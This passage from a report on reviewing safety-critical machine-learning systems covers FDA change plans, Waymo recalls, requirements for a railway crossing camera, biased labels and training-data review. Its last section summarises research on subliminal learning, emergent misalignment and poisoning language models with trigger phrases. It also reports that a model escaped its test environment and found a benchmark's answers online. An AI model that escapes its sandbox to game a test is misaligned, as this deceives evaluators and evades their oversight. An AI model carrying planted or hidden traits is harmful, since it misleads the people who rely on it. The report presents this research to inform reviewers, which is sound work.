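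FDA wants each new version compared with both the original device and the latest version. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, ten updates could each lose one percentage point and pass, for a total loss of ten points. FDA also limits retries. If a version fails its criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release that version, unless the cause turns out to lie outside the plan. The guidance isn't binding, but approved plans have legal force. A manufacturer that departs from its plan will generally be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, and FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

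FDA is less demanding about what happens after an update. It expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance and to describe their surveillance plans. But it mentions returning to an earlier version only in the questions it suggests they consider, and it lets manufacturers argue that they don't need a plan to monitor performance in real use. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after it goes on sale, points out that FDA's database of adverse events doesn't capture a gradual decline in performance, because it isn't a reportable event.

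At least one manufacturer has used a plan for a substantial update to its product, Fibresolve, which is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the developers had to check that the new version was not inferior to the original in particular groups of patients. A review panel elsewhere could adopt these conditions directly.

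Most manufacturers don't use the plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found them for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. They call this a missed opportunity and suspect barriers that nobody has identified, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Part of the reason may be that some manufacturers never intend to retrain their models, so they have no use for a plan. The consultancy Innolitics counted three plans among 27 AI devices in its review *April 2026* (2026), after two in March, but these numbers are too small to establish a trend.

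FDA (2025) reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025, and it is final. FDA's separate guidance for medical devices in general, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, is a draft. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the agency lists it among the documents it wants to finish in 2026. Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, a substantial change normally requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change during the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

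### Robotaxis and closed roads

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has more driving data than most manufacturers could expect to collect. It has long said that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

In November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that the robotaxis had driven through construction zones.

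On 20 November, Waymo announced two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, Claims Journal, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes and reports that the cars are staying off freeways until Waymo has a final fix.

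A low injury rate is compatible with the recalls. A car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anyone doesn't raise the injury rate, and 11 such events would hardly change any average over millions of miles. Waymo would have to count them separately, as Breck and colleagues recommend for important groups of cases. One case, rather than 800, is enough reason to investigate, because the acceptable number of robotaxis driving towards road workers is close to zero.

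Waymo had reason to look for this failure. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported an earlier recall of thousands of cars after several had driven past ramp-closure signs. The repetition also suggests that returning to the previous software would not have helped, because earlier versions probably had a similar weakness. Removing freeways from the operational design domain reduced the risk at once. Teams should prepare to restrict the domain as carefully as they prepare to restore an old version.

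Supporters of continuous checks can fairly point out that the cars were taken off the freeways because of incidents in service. Critics can reply that the cars had already driven through construction zones by then, and that in California the state made the decision.

### Harm before detection

The Waymo case raises the main objection, that monitoring detects failures only after they happen. In the hospital example, the team expects 16 wrong readings before the alarm, even if it learns each outcome immediately. That may be acceptable if a doctor checks every scan. For a component that lands an aircraft, the first failure could kill everyone on board before anyone could restore the previous version. Monitoring is also slowest to detect rare and severe failures, where delay does the most harm, because they provide the fewest cases for a statistical test.

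Indirect measures reduce this problem without solving it. A runtime guard can stop a cart within a fraction of a second, without waiting for statistics, but only for the kinds of failure its designers foresaw. An alarm for unusual inputs can warn the team before any accident if the detector works and the dangerous inputs look unusual.

Teams can combine gates with continuous monitoring. *Applying GAMP® Concepts to Machine Learning* (Staib, Williams and Wyn, 2023) describes such a combination for drug and device companies. Managers decide at a "tollgate" whether to invest in full development, and the team later tests the finished model before release. In operation, the team monitors the system and puts code, data and models under change control. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) adds shift detection and oversight of retraining to the existing approval process for aircraft.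 Its framework is conceptual, so it doesn't show how much safer the combination would be.

The FDA's change plans are the most developed version of this idea in use. Before a device goes on sale, the regulator decides both whether to allow it and how the manufacturer may change it later. A review panel could do the same for the warehouse cart. Before release, it would ask which failures the team can detect, how long detection takes, how many people the new version could harm in the meantime, and who can withdraw it at night or on a weekend. The answers would become exit criteria, like a limit on the error rate.

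If the hospital's panel considers the 60 extra errors in the table above too many but would accept 11, it could approve a release to 5 per cent of patients and wait two years for a reliable result. It might also decide that two years is too long and pay specialists to reread more scans. If even one extra error is unacceptable, no release is small enough, and the team has to produce its evidence before the software reads any patient's scan.

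## Can requirements for a learned function be precise enough to review?

An alarm for a doubled error rate is useful only if someone has decided what counts as an error and how many errors are acceptable. A safety case depends on the same two decisions. Conventional projects record these decisions in the requirements, which NASA wants to be quantitative, unambiguous and individually verifiable. Engineers disagree about whether anyone can write such requirements for a learned component. Some think it is enough to state the results the component must achieve, others regard the training data as the real specification, and still others point out that teams use machine learning because they can't write a full specification.

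### Stating what the component must achieve

A team can require a learned component to reach a level of performance under stated conditions without specifying how it works inside, just as a railway specifies a signal lamp's brightness and colour and leaves the electronics to the manufacturer. This works because the rest of the system depends only on the component's outputs. The brakes on the warehouse cart need a warning in time, whether it comes from a network or from hand-written rules. SMIRK's limit on missed pedestrians is a requirement of this kind. The AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues relies on such requirements throughout. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS safety requirements always concern the model's performance and robustness.

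In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) show how exact these requirements can be. They altered photographs in eight ways, such as adding frost or blur, and asked roughly 2,000 people to recognise cars in them. From the answers they estimated how much an image could change before people became worse at recognising the cars, on a scale where 0 means no visible loss of quality. For frost, they require that a model's accuracy not fall as long as the change is 0.84 or less. A computer can check this. On 13 existing models, the method found weaknesses that other methods could not detect.

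However, the requirement compares a model only with itself. A model that recognises 60 per cent of cars in both clear and frosty photographs would pass, so a panel would also need an absolute limit.

The main weakness of requirements at the boundary is that somebody has to list the conditions. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, start from a standard formula in requirements engineering:

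D, S ⊨ R

The requirement R is satisfied if the assumptions D about the surroundings hold and the machine behaves as specified in S. For a learned component, D is usually incomplete. Bennaceur and colleagues used a program to generate scenarios for a simulated car with a learned pedestrian detector, varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction. The car failed to brake properly for some children, in some bad weather, and for some people who crossed from left to right. Most panels would think of children and weather, but few would ask for separate figures for each direction of crossing, and an average over both could hide the problem.

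### Training data as the specification

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) write in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that the data "encode the requirements we wish to be embodied in our ML model". The National Academies likewise describe the training examples as the component's specification. The best argument for this view is that a learned component gets the meaning of its requirements only from the data.

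In *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions*, Yan and Bengtsson (2026) explain that a camera system that looks for obstacles on a railway line should ignore cardboard boxes, newspapers and loose umbrellas, but not an umbrella with a person under it. A requirements document can list these cases, but if the annotators mark cardboard boxes as obstacles, the system will probably stop trains for them anyway. Yan and Bengtsson also warn that such systems can't detect objects that nobody labelled during training. A panel that approves the word "obstacle" without reading the instructions to annotators has therefore left much of the requirement unexamined.

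The training data cannot be the whole specification, because then a network that faithfully copied a mislabelled example would be behaving correctly. When reviewers call a label wrong, they compare it with an intention that exists outside the data. A collection of images also fits many different rules, as the bear detector that relied on snow showed, and nobody can look through a million images to find out which rule the team meant.

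It makes more sense to treat the data like code in conventional software, as something people produce to meet a requirement. The National Academies call the examples a specification, but they effectively treat them this way too, since they want designers to specify how many examples are needed and how they must vary. For a component that detects vehicles, the requirement might call for vehicles of different heights, widths, colours and speeds, a list that a panel can read and criticise in an afternoon.

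### Functions that nobody can specify

Hu and colleagues also write that "the inability to specify clear requirements is the reason to use ML". For example, nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make a car. If a team could state the complete rule, it could program it and would not need to train a model. On this view, a review panel that demands a full specification is asking for something the team cannot provide.

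This argument is right that people can't explain how they recognise a cow, but they still agree on whether an animal is one, so a requirement can specify the correct results. That agreement is enough for a panel to count wrong answers without knowing how people reach the right ones. Hu and colleagues draw the same conclusion, since they go on to write requirements that a computer can check.

The argument is much stronger where people disagree about the right answer. Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, studied 15 months of work on a system that sorts citizens' proposals by theme for Brazil's national participation platform. Developers, moderators and the government body responsible for the platform passed the list of themes among themselves. When the list seemed nearly finished, the response was "that's not at all what I want". The team eventually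 adapted an official government vocabulary that carried authority and was familiar to managers, but even the director of the government body criticised it as the language of administrators rather than citizens.

Reviewers could hardly have frozen the right list early on, because the people involved worked out what they wanted by looking at results. But they could have asked who had authority to settle the list, since that remained unclear.

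### A camera at a level crossing

Suppose a railway wants a camera, with software that includes a learned component, to check a level crossing after the barriers close so that the signals can stop a train if something is in the way. A requirements panel should be able to trace the requirements from the accident they are meant to prevent to the number that test engineers will measure, and then to what happens when conditions are too bad for the camera. The figures in this example are invented.

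| Link | What the team writes | What the panel asks |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A train hits a person, animal or vehicle on the crossing | What else could prevent the collision if the camera fails? |
| Component requirement | With the barriers closed, report any person, and any animal or solid object longer than 50 cm, within two seconds | Does this include people lying down and loads that have fallen off lorries? |
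| Operational design domain | Daylight, twilight or lamplit darkness, each in clear weather, rain, snow or fog, with visibility of at least 60 metres | How often is visibility lower than that? |
| Data requirement | In each of the 12 combinations, obstacles of every kind, in every part of the crossing, from at least 20 sites | How does the team know what was really there? |
| Metric | Obstacles missed, divided by obstacles present | Does a cow that stands there for an hour count once or a thousand times? |
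| Threshold | At most 1 miss in 1,000 in each combination, and at most one false alarm per crossing per month | Where do these numbers come from? |
| Behaviour outside the domain | Report "unable to check" and keep the signals at stop | How does the system detect that it has left the domain? |

The threshold has to come from the hazard. If the railway has 200 such crossings and each has an obstacle on it five times a year when a train is due, there are 1,000 obstacles a year. A camera that misses 1 in 1,000 will miss about one a year. If the driver sees the missed obstacle and stops in nine cases out of ten, the railway can expect one collision in ten years. Whoever is responsible for safety on the railway can accept or reject that figure, and the panel can check each step of the calculation. The panel should check the nine-in-ten assumption first, because drivers can't see far in fog either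 and will be least able to help when the camera is most likely to fail.

For the same reason, the limit applies separately to each combination of light and weather. Suppose the team tests the camera on 100,000 obstacles, of which 1,000 appear in fog at night. An average limit of 1 miss in 1,000 would permit 100 misses. The camera could pass with 50 of those misses in fog at night, where it would have missed one obstacle in 20. Twelve separate limits do require many more tests than one average.

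The operational design domain needs numbers too. EASA asks companies to trace the component's domain to the conditions in which the whole system will operate. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) explain that the component's domain must be more detailed than the system's, because the team uses it to write data requirements and check whether the data are complete. A railway manager may be satisfied with "winter", but the camera's domain needs limits on visibility, light and snow on the lens. EASA doesn't prescribe a way to work these out, so Werner and colleagues propose a procedure and a standard table. They tried it on a neural network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, and the resulting domain was more detailed than earlier ones for the same task, though a detailed domain may still omit an important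 condition.

The panel may also find that the requirement is sound but a camera can't meet it. Yan and Bengtsson report that cameras perform much worse in bad weather and poor light, whereas radar works well in fog and rain. A team could combine the two. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) calculate the remaining risk of such a design for driverless freight trains. Their final version has three independent modules, each with two channels, and a voter that combines their results. They conclude that the detection function can deserve high confidence despite realistic errors in its neural networks. The calculation assumes that the modules are independent, so a panel should ask what could make all three fail at once.

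Teams can easily omit behaviour outside the domain from the requirements, because it seems to be someone else's responsibility. The National Academies want teams to train a separate model to detect when a system leaves its domain, using examples of all the ways this can happen. At the crossing, these might include a frozen lens and a broken lamp. The detector will also make mistakes, so it needs its own threshold.

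Unfamiliar objects, such as a piano that has slid off a lorry, can also appear inside the domain. The committee sees a paradox in collecting examples of them, because a team will usually want to train on the examples, and then they are no longer unfamiliar. The team can keep some back for testing, but it can't check in advance whether they resemble the unfamiliar objects the system will encounter later.

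### Requirements to send back

The requirement "The camera shall achieve 95 per cent accuracy" is nearly worthless, even though it contains a number. If 1 per cent of checks involve an obstacle, a camera that always reports a clear crossing would pass with 99 per cent accuracy. The requirement specifies no conditions, so the team could test only in summer daylight. It also treats stopping needlessly and failing to detect a child as equal errors.

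No test can confirm that a system meets the requirement "The camera shall detect all obstacles," even though it looks stricter than one that allows some misses. The National Academies state that learned perception will never be perfect. If a team knows that it can't meet a requirement, it will decide for itself how far it may fall short, and that is the most important number for the panel to control.

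"At least as reliable as a human" can work as a requirement after an experiment like the one by Hu and colleagues. Without one, the team is left to choose which human, which images and how much time to allow. A human standard may also be too lenient for a crossing at night, when people see badly.

A panel should also reject a limit on misses that has no matching limit on false alarms, because a camera that always reports an obstacle would meet it. Yan and Bengtsson list minimal train delays among the properties of an ideal detector. They also describe draft Swedish rules that require a detector to reliably find a human-sized object and ignore things like paper and piled-up snow. Those rules are a reasonable start for a regulator, but a project would have to turn "reliably" and "human-sized" into figures and decide whether a toddler counts as human-sized.

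### When the label is not the thing wanted

A requirement can pass all these checks and still specify the wrong thing. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, distinguish three things that teams tend to confuse: the target, which is what a system claims to predict; a proxy, which is a measurable substitute for something harder to observe; and the label, which is the recorded value the model learns from. If the label is only a proxy, the model may learn to predict the proxy very well but the target badly.

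The best-known case comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra attention to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm. It was supposed to identify the patients with the greatest needs, but its training label was the cost of their care in the following year. Cost seemed a sensible choice because care for sick people usually costs more, the data were already on file, and one aim of the programme was to save money.

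Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the highest 5 per cent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which the researchers attribute to unequal access to care and to Black patients' experience of the health system. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection into the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Correcting this difference would have raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The algorithm did not use race as an input,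 so removing race could not have solved the problem.

A requirements panel might well have approved this algorithm. The requirement "Predict next year's cost to within a stated margin, for Black and White patients separately" is quantitative and verifiable, and it looks fair. To find the problem, the panel would have had to ask what the cost prediction was for.

To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The choice of label had a smaller effect on how well the models predicted costs. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5 per cent of all costs under the cost model and 12.1 per cent under the chronic-conditions model. Doctors could also decide whom to enrol,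 but they corrected only a small part of the imbalance.

The number of recorded illnesses is also a proxy for health. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has fewer diagnoses on file, so the new label probably reduced the problem without removing it. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) reanalyses the same data and reports that if cost is the only label available, leaving out some of the inputs can make the tool both fairer and more accurate about health.

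A team can look for a biased label before the main training run. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a check on 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the available data, that is meant to show which of several labels is the most biased. The check can compare only labels the team already has. Adebamowo and colleagues offer ten prompts that reviewers can paste into a form, but they support the prompts with argument and published examples rather than a trial.

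The label for the level crossing is also a proxy. The railway wants to know whether anything was on the crossing, but the label records whether an annotator saw anything in the picture. In thick fog, an annotator may miss a person and label the crossing clear. If the camera system misses the same person, the test counts its answer as correct, and its results in fog look better than they should. To avoid this, staff could place dummies and vehicles at known positions, or use radar to record what was there.

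### What practitioners report

Surveys suggest that many teams never write a requirement precise enough for a panel to criticise. For *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues collected 188 complete responses from 25 countries between January and April 2022. They asked what was most likely to make a project fail, and the most common theme in the 139 answers was difficulty understanding the problem, followed by poor data and trouble managing expectations.

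Nearly 17 per cent of respondents said their projects did not document requirements at all. The most common format, at 37 per cent, was a notebook, which mixes program code with comments and results. Only 11 per cent said requirements engineers dealt with the requirements, while more than half named project leaders or data scientists. Two-thirds considered managing customers' expectations one of the hardest tasks, and 57 per cent said the same of aligning requirements with data.

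Earlier surveys found similar difficulties. Kalinowski and colleagues describe a 2019 survey of 278 people in Japan, who had particular trouble making decisions with customers and testing systems without a reliable source of correct answers. Another 2019 study combined 14 interviews with a survey of 342 people in 26 countries. According to *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026), that study found that machine-learning development differs systematically from conventional software development in requirements work, data management, testing and deployment.

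These answers are opinions, and Kalinowski and colleagues recruited respondents mostly through partner companies and social media. Banking and health care were among the most common sectors, so the answers may not apply to railways or aircraft, where teams are used to writing things down. A newer survey, in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), drew 143 responses from 1,720 invitations, but it asked practitioners to judge 43 proposed audit requirements, so it can't update the findings on why projects fail.

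The Brazilian project provides newer evidence, though only from one team. Ferreira and colleagues reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from 43 project documents and other records. The team had formally recorded 38 of them, including none of the 17 criteria for the project's success. One participant expected "a high hit rate", but nobody had defined what that meant.

Some of the resulting problems had little to do with machine learning. The product team expected three categories with their scores and received one category with three scores. The developers had run the model on graphics processors, which the production servers did not have. A conventional requirements review would probably have caught both problems. Ferreira worked on the project as an engineer, which allowed unusually good access to the records but also makes the study an insider's account.

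### What changes for the panel

A brake must meet its requirement every time, so one failed test shows that it doesn't comply. The crossing camera is allowed to miss 1 obstacle in 1,000, so a single miss during testing doesn't break the requirement, even if the obstacle was a bus in full daylight. The panel has to decide in advance which individual failures are unacceptable whatever the average. It could, for example, require the team to explain every vehicle missed in daylight before the project continues.

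The timing also changes, because a panel can't tell whether a learned component's requirement is achievable until somebody has trained a model. The National Academies recommend collecting some data, training on increasing amounts of it and plotting a learning curve. Suppose a trial camera trained on 5,000 obstacles misses 8 in 1,000, and the team estimates from the curve that the error rate halves each time the data quadruples. To reach 1 in 1,000, the rate must halve three times, so the team needs 64 times as much data, or 320,000 obstacles. The panel can then compare the cost of collecting them with the cost of adding radar or slowing the trains.

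The committee also suggests that several teams write the requirements independently, since agreement between them is a sign that the requirements are valid. This would be excessive for most software, but it takes little effort and can reveal missing conditions. It works best if the teams have different backgrounds, because two teams of camera engineers may miss the same condition.

Finally, the panel has to expect and control changes made after testing. Bennaceur and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to change the component, the requirement or the stated domain, any of which can be right. When their simulated car failed in extreme fog, they took it as a sign that the domain needed clearer limits. But rewriting the stated domain takes a minute, while collecting thousands of images of obstacles in fog may take a winter, so a team that is behind schedule will be tempted to declare fog outside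 the domain. Since this doesn't reduce the fog at the crossing, the panel should accept the narrower domain only if the signals will stay at stop on foggy nights and the railway has agreed to the delays.

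## Does reviewing the training data show how a model will behave?

The requirements for the level-crossing camera call for pictures of obstacles in 12 combinations of light and weather, from at least 20 sites. A panel can check whether the team has collected them. For a camera with one narrow task, it is partly true that training examples do the job of code in ordinary software, so that reading them shows what the finished component will do. Experiments since 2025 have made this claim hard to defend for language models.

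### What a panel can establish

The panel can answer many questions before the main training run by asking for records and testing a few of them. If the project holds a Data Readiness Review, the panel can do this there.

| Matter | Records to ask for | A check the panel can make |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and rights | Source, date and licence or consent for each batch, and the name and version of any model that generated examples | Pick 20 examples at random and follow each one back to its source |
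| Collection | Camera type, settings, sites, dates, and the rule for choosing which footage to keep | Compare the camera with the one the railway will install |
| Labelling | Instructions to annotators, who labelled what, and how often two annotators disagreed | Have a specialist relabel 1,000 examples without seeing the original labels |
| Changes | A log of every deletion, crop, correction and artificial addition | Repeat the logged steps on the raw files and compare the result |
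| Coverage | Number of examples for each combination of conditions in the operational design domain | Name an awkward combination and ask to see the pictures |
| Separation | The rule that divided examples into training, tuning and test sets | Search for copies, and for the same site on the same day, in more than one set |

The team should also compute a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. Without it, the panel can't tell whether the team trained on the data the panel reviewed. Many teams record the answers in a datasheet, a document of a few pages that accompanies the data. The people who gathered the data usually write the datasheet, so the panel should test its claims.

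Suppose the specialist finds 20 wrong labels among the 1,000. The error rate in the whole set is then probably between 1 and 3 per cent. This may do little harm in the training data, because scattered mistakes tend to cancel out. But the same error rate in the test data would make it impossible to verify the crossing camera's limit of 1 miss in 1,000, since wrong labels would outnumber the permitted misses by about 20 to 1. The panel could therefore accept the training labels and still send back the test labels.

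Manufacturers keep similar records for parts. The lot number on an aircraft bolt leads to a certificate for the steel, a record of the heat treatment and the name of an inspector. If one bolt breaks, the manufacturer can find all the others made from the same steel. Good data records allow the same kind of search. If the railway discovers that one site's camera was out of focus all winter, the team can find all the pictures from that site and every model trained on them.

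Metallurgists know how the composition of steel affects its strength, so a certificate for the steel is evidence about the bolt. Nobody has a comparable theory that would let the panel predict a network's behaviour from its training pictures. Repairs also differ, because a mechanic can replace one bad bolt, but a team that wants to remove the effect of one bad batch of pictures generally has to train the network again.

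### Test answers that reach the model

Separating the test data, one of the items in the table, is harder than it sounds. Information from the test can reach the model, which makes its score look better than its performance on new cases will be. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) note in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* that practitioners have long recognised this problem, called leakage, as a leading cause of errors in applications of machine learning.

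Test data usually leaks into training by accident. A team may divide the pictures at random, so that pictures of the same lorry, which stood on the crossing for ten minutes, end up in both the training set and the test set. Or the team may adjust the brightness of every picture using an average that includes the test pictures. Leakage can also occur when an input gives the answer away. If staff photographed all the dummy obstacles with a newer camera, the network could learn to recognise the camera instead of the obstacles.

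Near-copies of training pictures in the test set can greatly inflate a model's score. A model might be wrong on 10 per cent of new pictures but on only 1 per cent of near-copies. If half the test pictures are near-copies, the test will show an error rate of 5.5 per cent, and the panel will underestimate the model's error rate on new pictures by almost half.

Kapoor and Narayanan examine research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Outsiders can sometimes repeat such an analysis and find the leak. Companies seldom publish their test sets, so it is harder to determine how often industry review panels miss leakage.

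Recent language models can also obtain the answers during the test. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped from its restricted test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. Inspecting the training data could not have prevented this. A panel should therefore ask what the model could access while the team was testing it.

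### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even if the records are complete, the labels are right and the test set is clean, the claim that good data produce good behaviour depends on whether a reviewer can recognise good data.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in work *Nature* published the following year. They gave a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a fondness for a particular animal, and had it produce unrelated material such as lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then trained another copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student took on the teacher's preference. The effect also occurred with computer code and written reasoning, and the traits included misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

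The original study relied mainly on an OpenAI training service that is no longer available. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment on models that anyone can download and extended it to actors and politicians. They filtered the 30,000 lists that each teacher wrote and kept 10,000 for training. Control students trained on lists from a model with no added preference. In one case, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers, compared with about 78 per cent for the student of a teacher instructed to love him.

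The same researchers tested whether a simple statistical program could tell a teacher's lists from control lists. Given one of each, it would pick out the teacher's list about 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. A reviewer who read all 10,000 lists would have found nothing to object to.

The effect is uneven, though. One of the three models tested, Ministral, hardly responded. With Qwen, the most affected model, some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. Lists of chess moves also transmitted preferences, but more weakly than numbers did.

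Researchers also disagree about when the effect occurs. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the instruction that precedes every conversation. They trained one student to favour wolves, using an instruction that began by calling the model ChatGPT. When they tested it with the same instruction, 97.9 per cent of its answers contained "wolf", compared with 0.9 per cent when the instruction called it Qwen.

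Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that preferences passed from teacher to student in a small model even when they trained all the weights. They also found transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or design. The second finding contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights for preferences to pass between them.

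But transfer between different models was usually much weaker. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, and their typical gain was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19 per cent showed a stronger preference than any control. The typical gain was less than one point, although the largest was 61 points.

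Tang and colleagues also found a possible way to detect the effect. They built artificial lists that copied only how often the teacher used each number. These lists still transferred 40 to 92 per cent of the preference in one family of models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in another, so counting how often each number appears might sometimes reveal a problem. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that students can acquire traits related to the teacher's rather than the same one, so a reviewer would also have to know what to test for afterwards.

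All this work concerns language models, so it is weak evidence about a camera at a level crossing. Still, a railway team might save money by having a larger model label its pictures. The team's network would then learn from the larger model's output, so the records should name that model.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Subliminal learning involves data with no visible fault, but even a visible fault can have effects that are hard to predict. Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security weakness. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment.

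OpenAI researchers reproduced this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they prepared one set of obviously wrong answers and one of subtly wrong answers. Training on either set caused broad misalignment, and the subtly wrong answers, which reviewers are more likely to miss, caused slightly more.

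*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) gives figures for a smaller model, OLMo 3 7B. Before the extra training, the model gave acceptable answers to more than 95 per cent of the test questions. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40 per cent of the time. Questions about safety and harm produced the most misaligned answers, but the training also affected answers about everyday relationships. A reviewer could identify the bad car advice as a defect but would have no reason to expect it to affect advice about friendships.

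Later work has made the effect look less orderly. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers induced misalignment and seemed able to remove it with a handful of good examples, but much of this recovery depended on the length of the answers in the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports large drops in misalignment when researchers recast advice as programming tasks, or the reverse, without changing the content. A reviewer who judges only what the examples mean would overlook their length and format.

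Training on harmless data can also make a model misaligned. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, describes a model trained on aesthetic preferences. Of its 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.88 per cent) counted as misaligned. Another group had measured 4.01 per cent after training on deliberately bad code, although with a different setup. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on people's online answers to chemistry questions. The most unpopular answers caused more misalignment than the most popular ones, but even the popular ones caused some. Part of the effect may therefore come from any narrow retraining, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training. The content of the examples still matters, but it does not reliably predict how much the model's behaviour will change.

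Mixing ordinary examples into the training data may reduce misalignment without removing it. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained six models on data that were half bad advice and half ordinary conversation, and only one became significantly misaligned, in 18 per cent of its answers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on mixtures of insecure code and helpful answers did well in standard tests but could still show misalignment when the prompt contained certain cues.

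The same training examples affect different models differently. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models and thirteen training sets and finds large differences in susceptibility to misalignment, with no clear link to model size. A low overall rate of misalignment sometimes concealed a large change in one behaviour, such as deception. A review of the data alone can't show how susceptible a particular model is or which of its behaviours will change.

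### A small number of corrupted documents

The bad examples in those experiments made up all or much of the extra training data. An attacker trying to plant a fault in a large model would usually control only a tiny share of its data. For years researchers assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models safer because they learn from so much text.

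In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of several sizes from scratch. They added a small number of documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a particular phrase. A few hundred were enough for every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The models behaved normally without the phrase, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the fault.

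The planted behaviour was harmless, and the largest model had 13 billion weights, compared with nearly 3 trillion for Kimi K3. In related experiments, further training on clean data somewhat weakened the planted behaviour. The same number of bad documents may not work on every model. But the result shows that a large collection does not necessarily prevent a few bad documents from affecting a model.

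### Taking data out

A team might hope to prevent a behaviour by leaving out the examples that teach it. Moonshot tried this with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it planned to let anyone download. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had seen the model become steadily better at exploiting software flaws during the later stages of training, though nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot attributed the improvement to security material in the general data and security exercises in the training by trial and reward, so it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

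Constantin reports that, in Moonshot's own test on real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released model solved 81 per cent, and the older K3 solved 33.3 per cent. The cuts therefore reduced the new model's gain over K3 from 57.2 points to 47.7, or by about a sixth.

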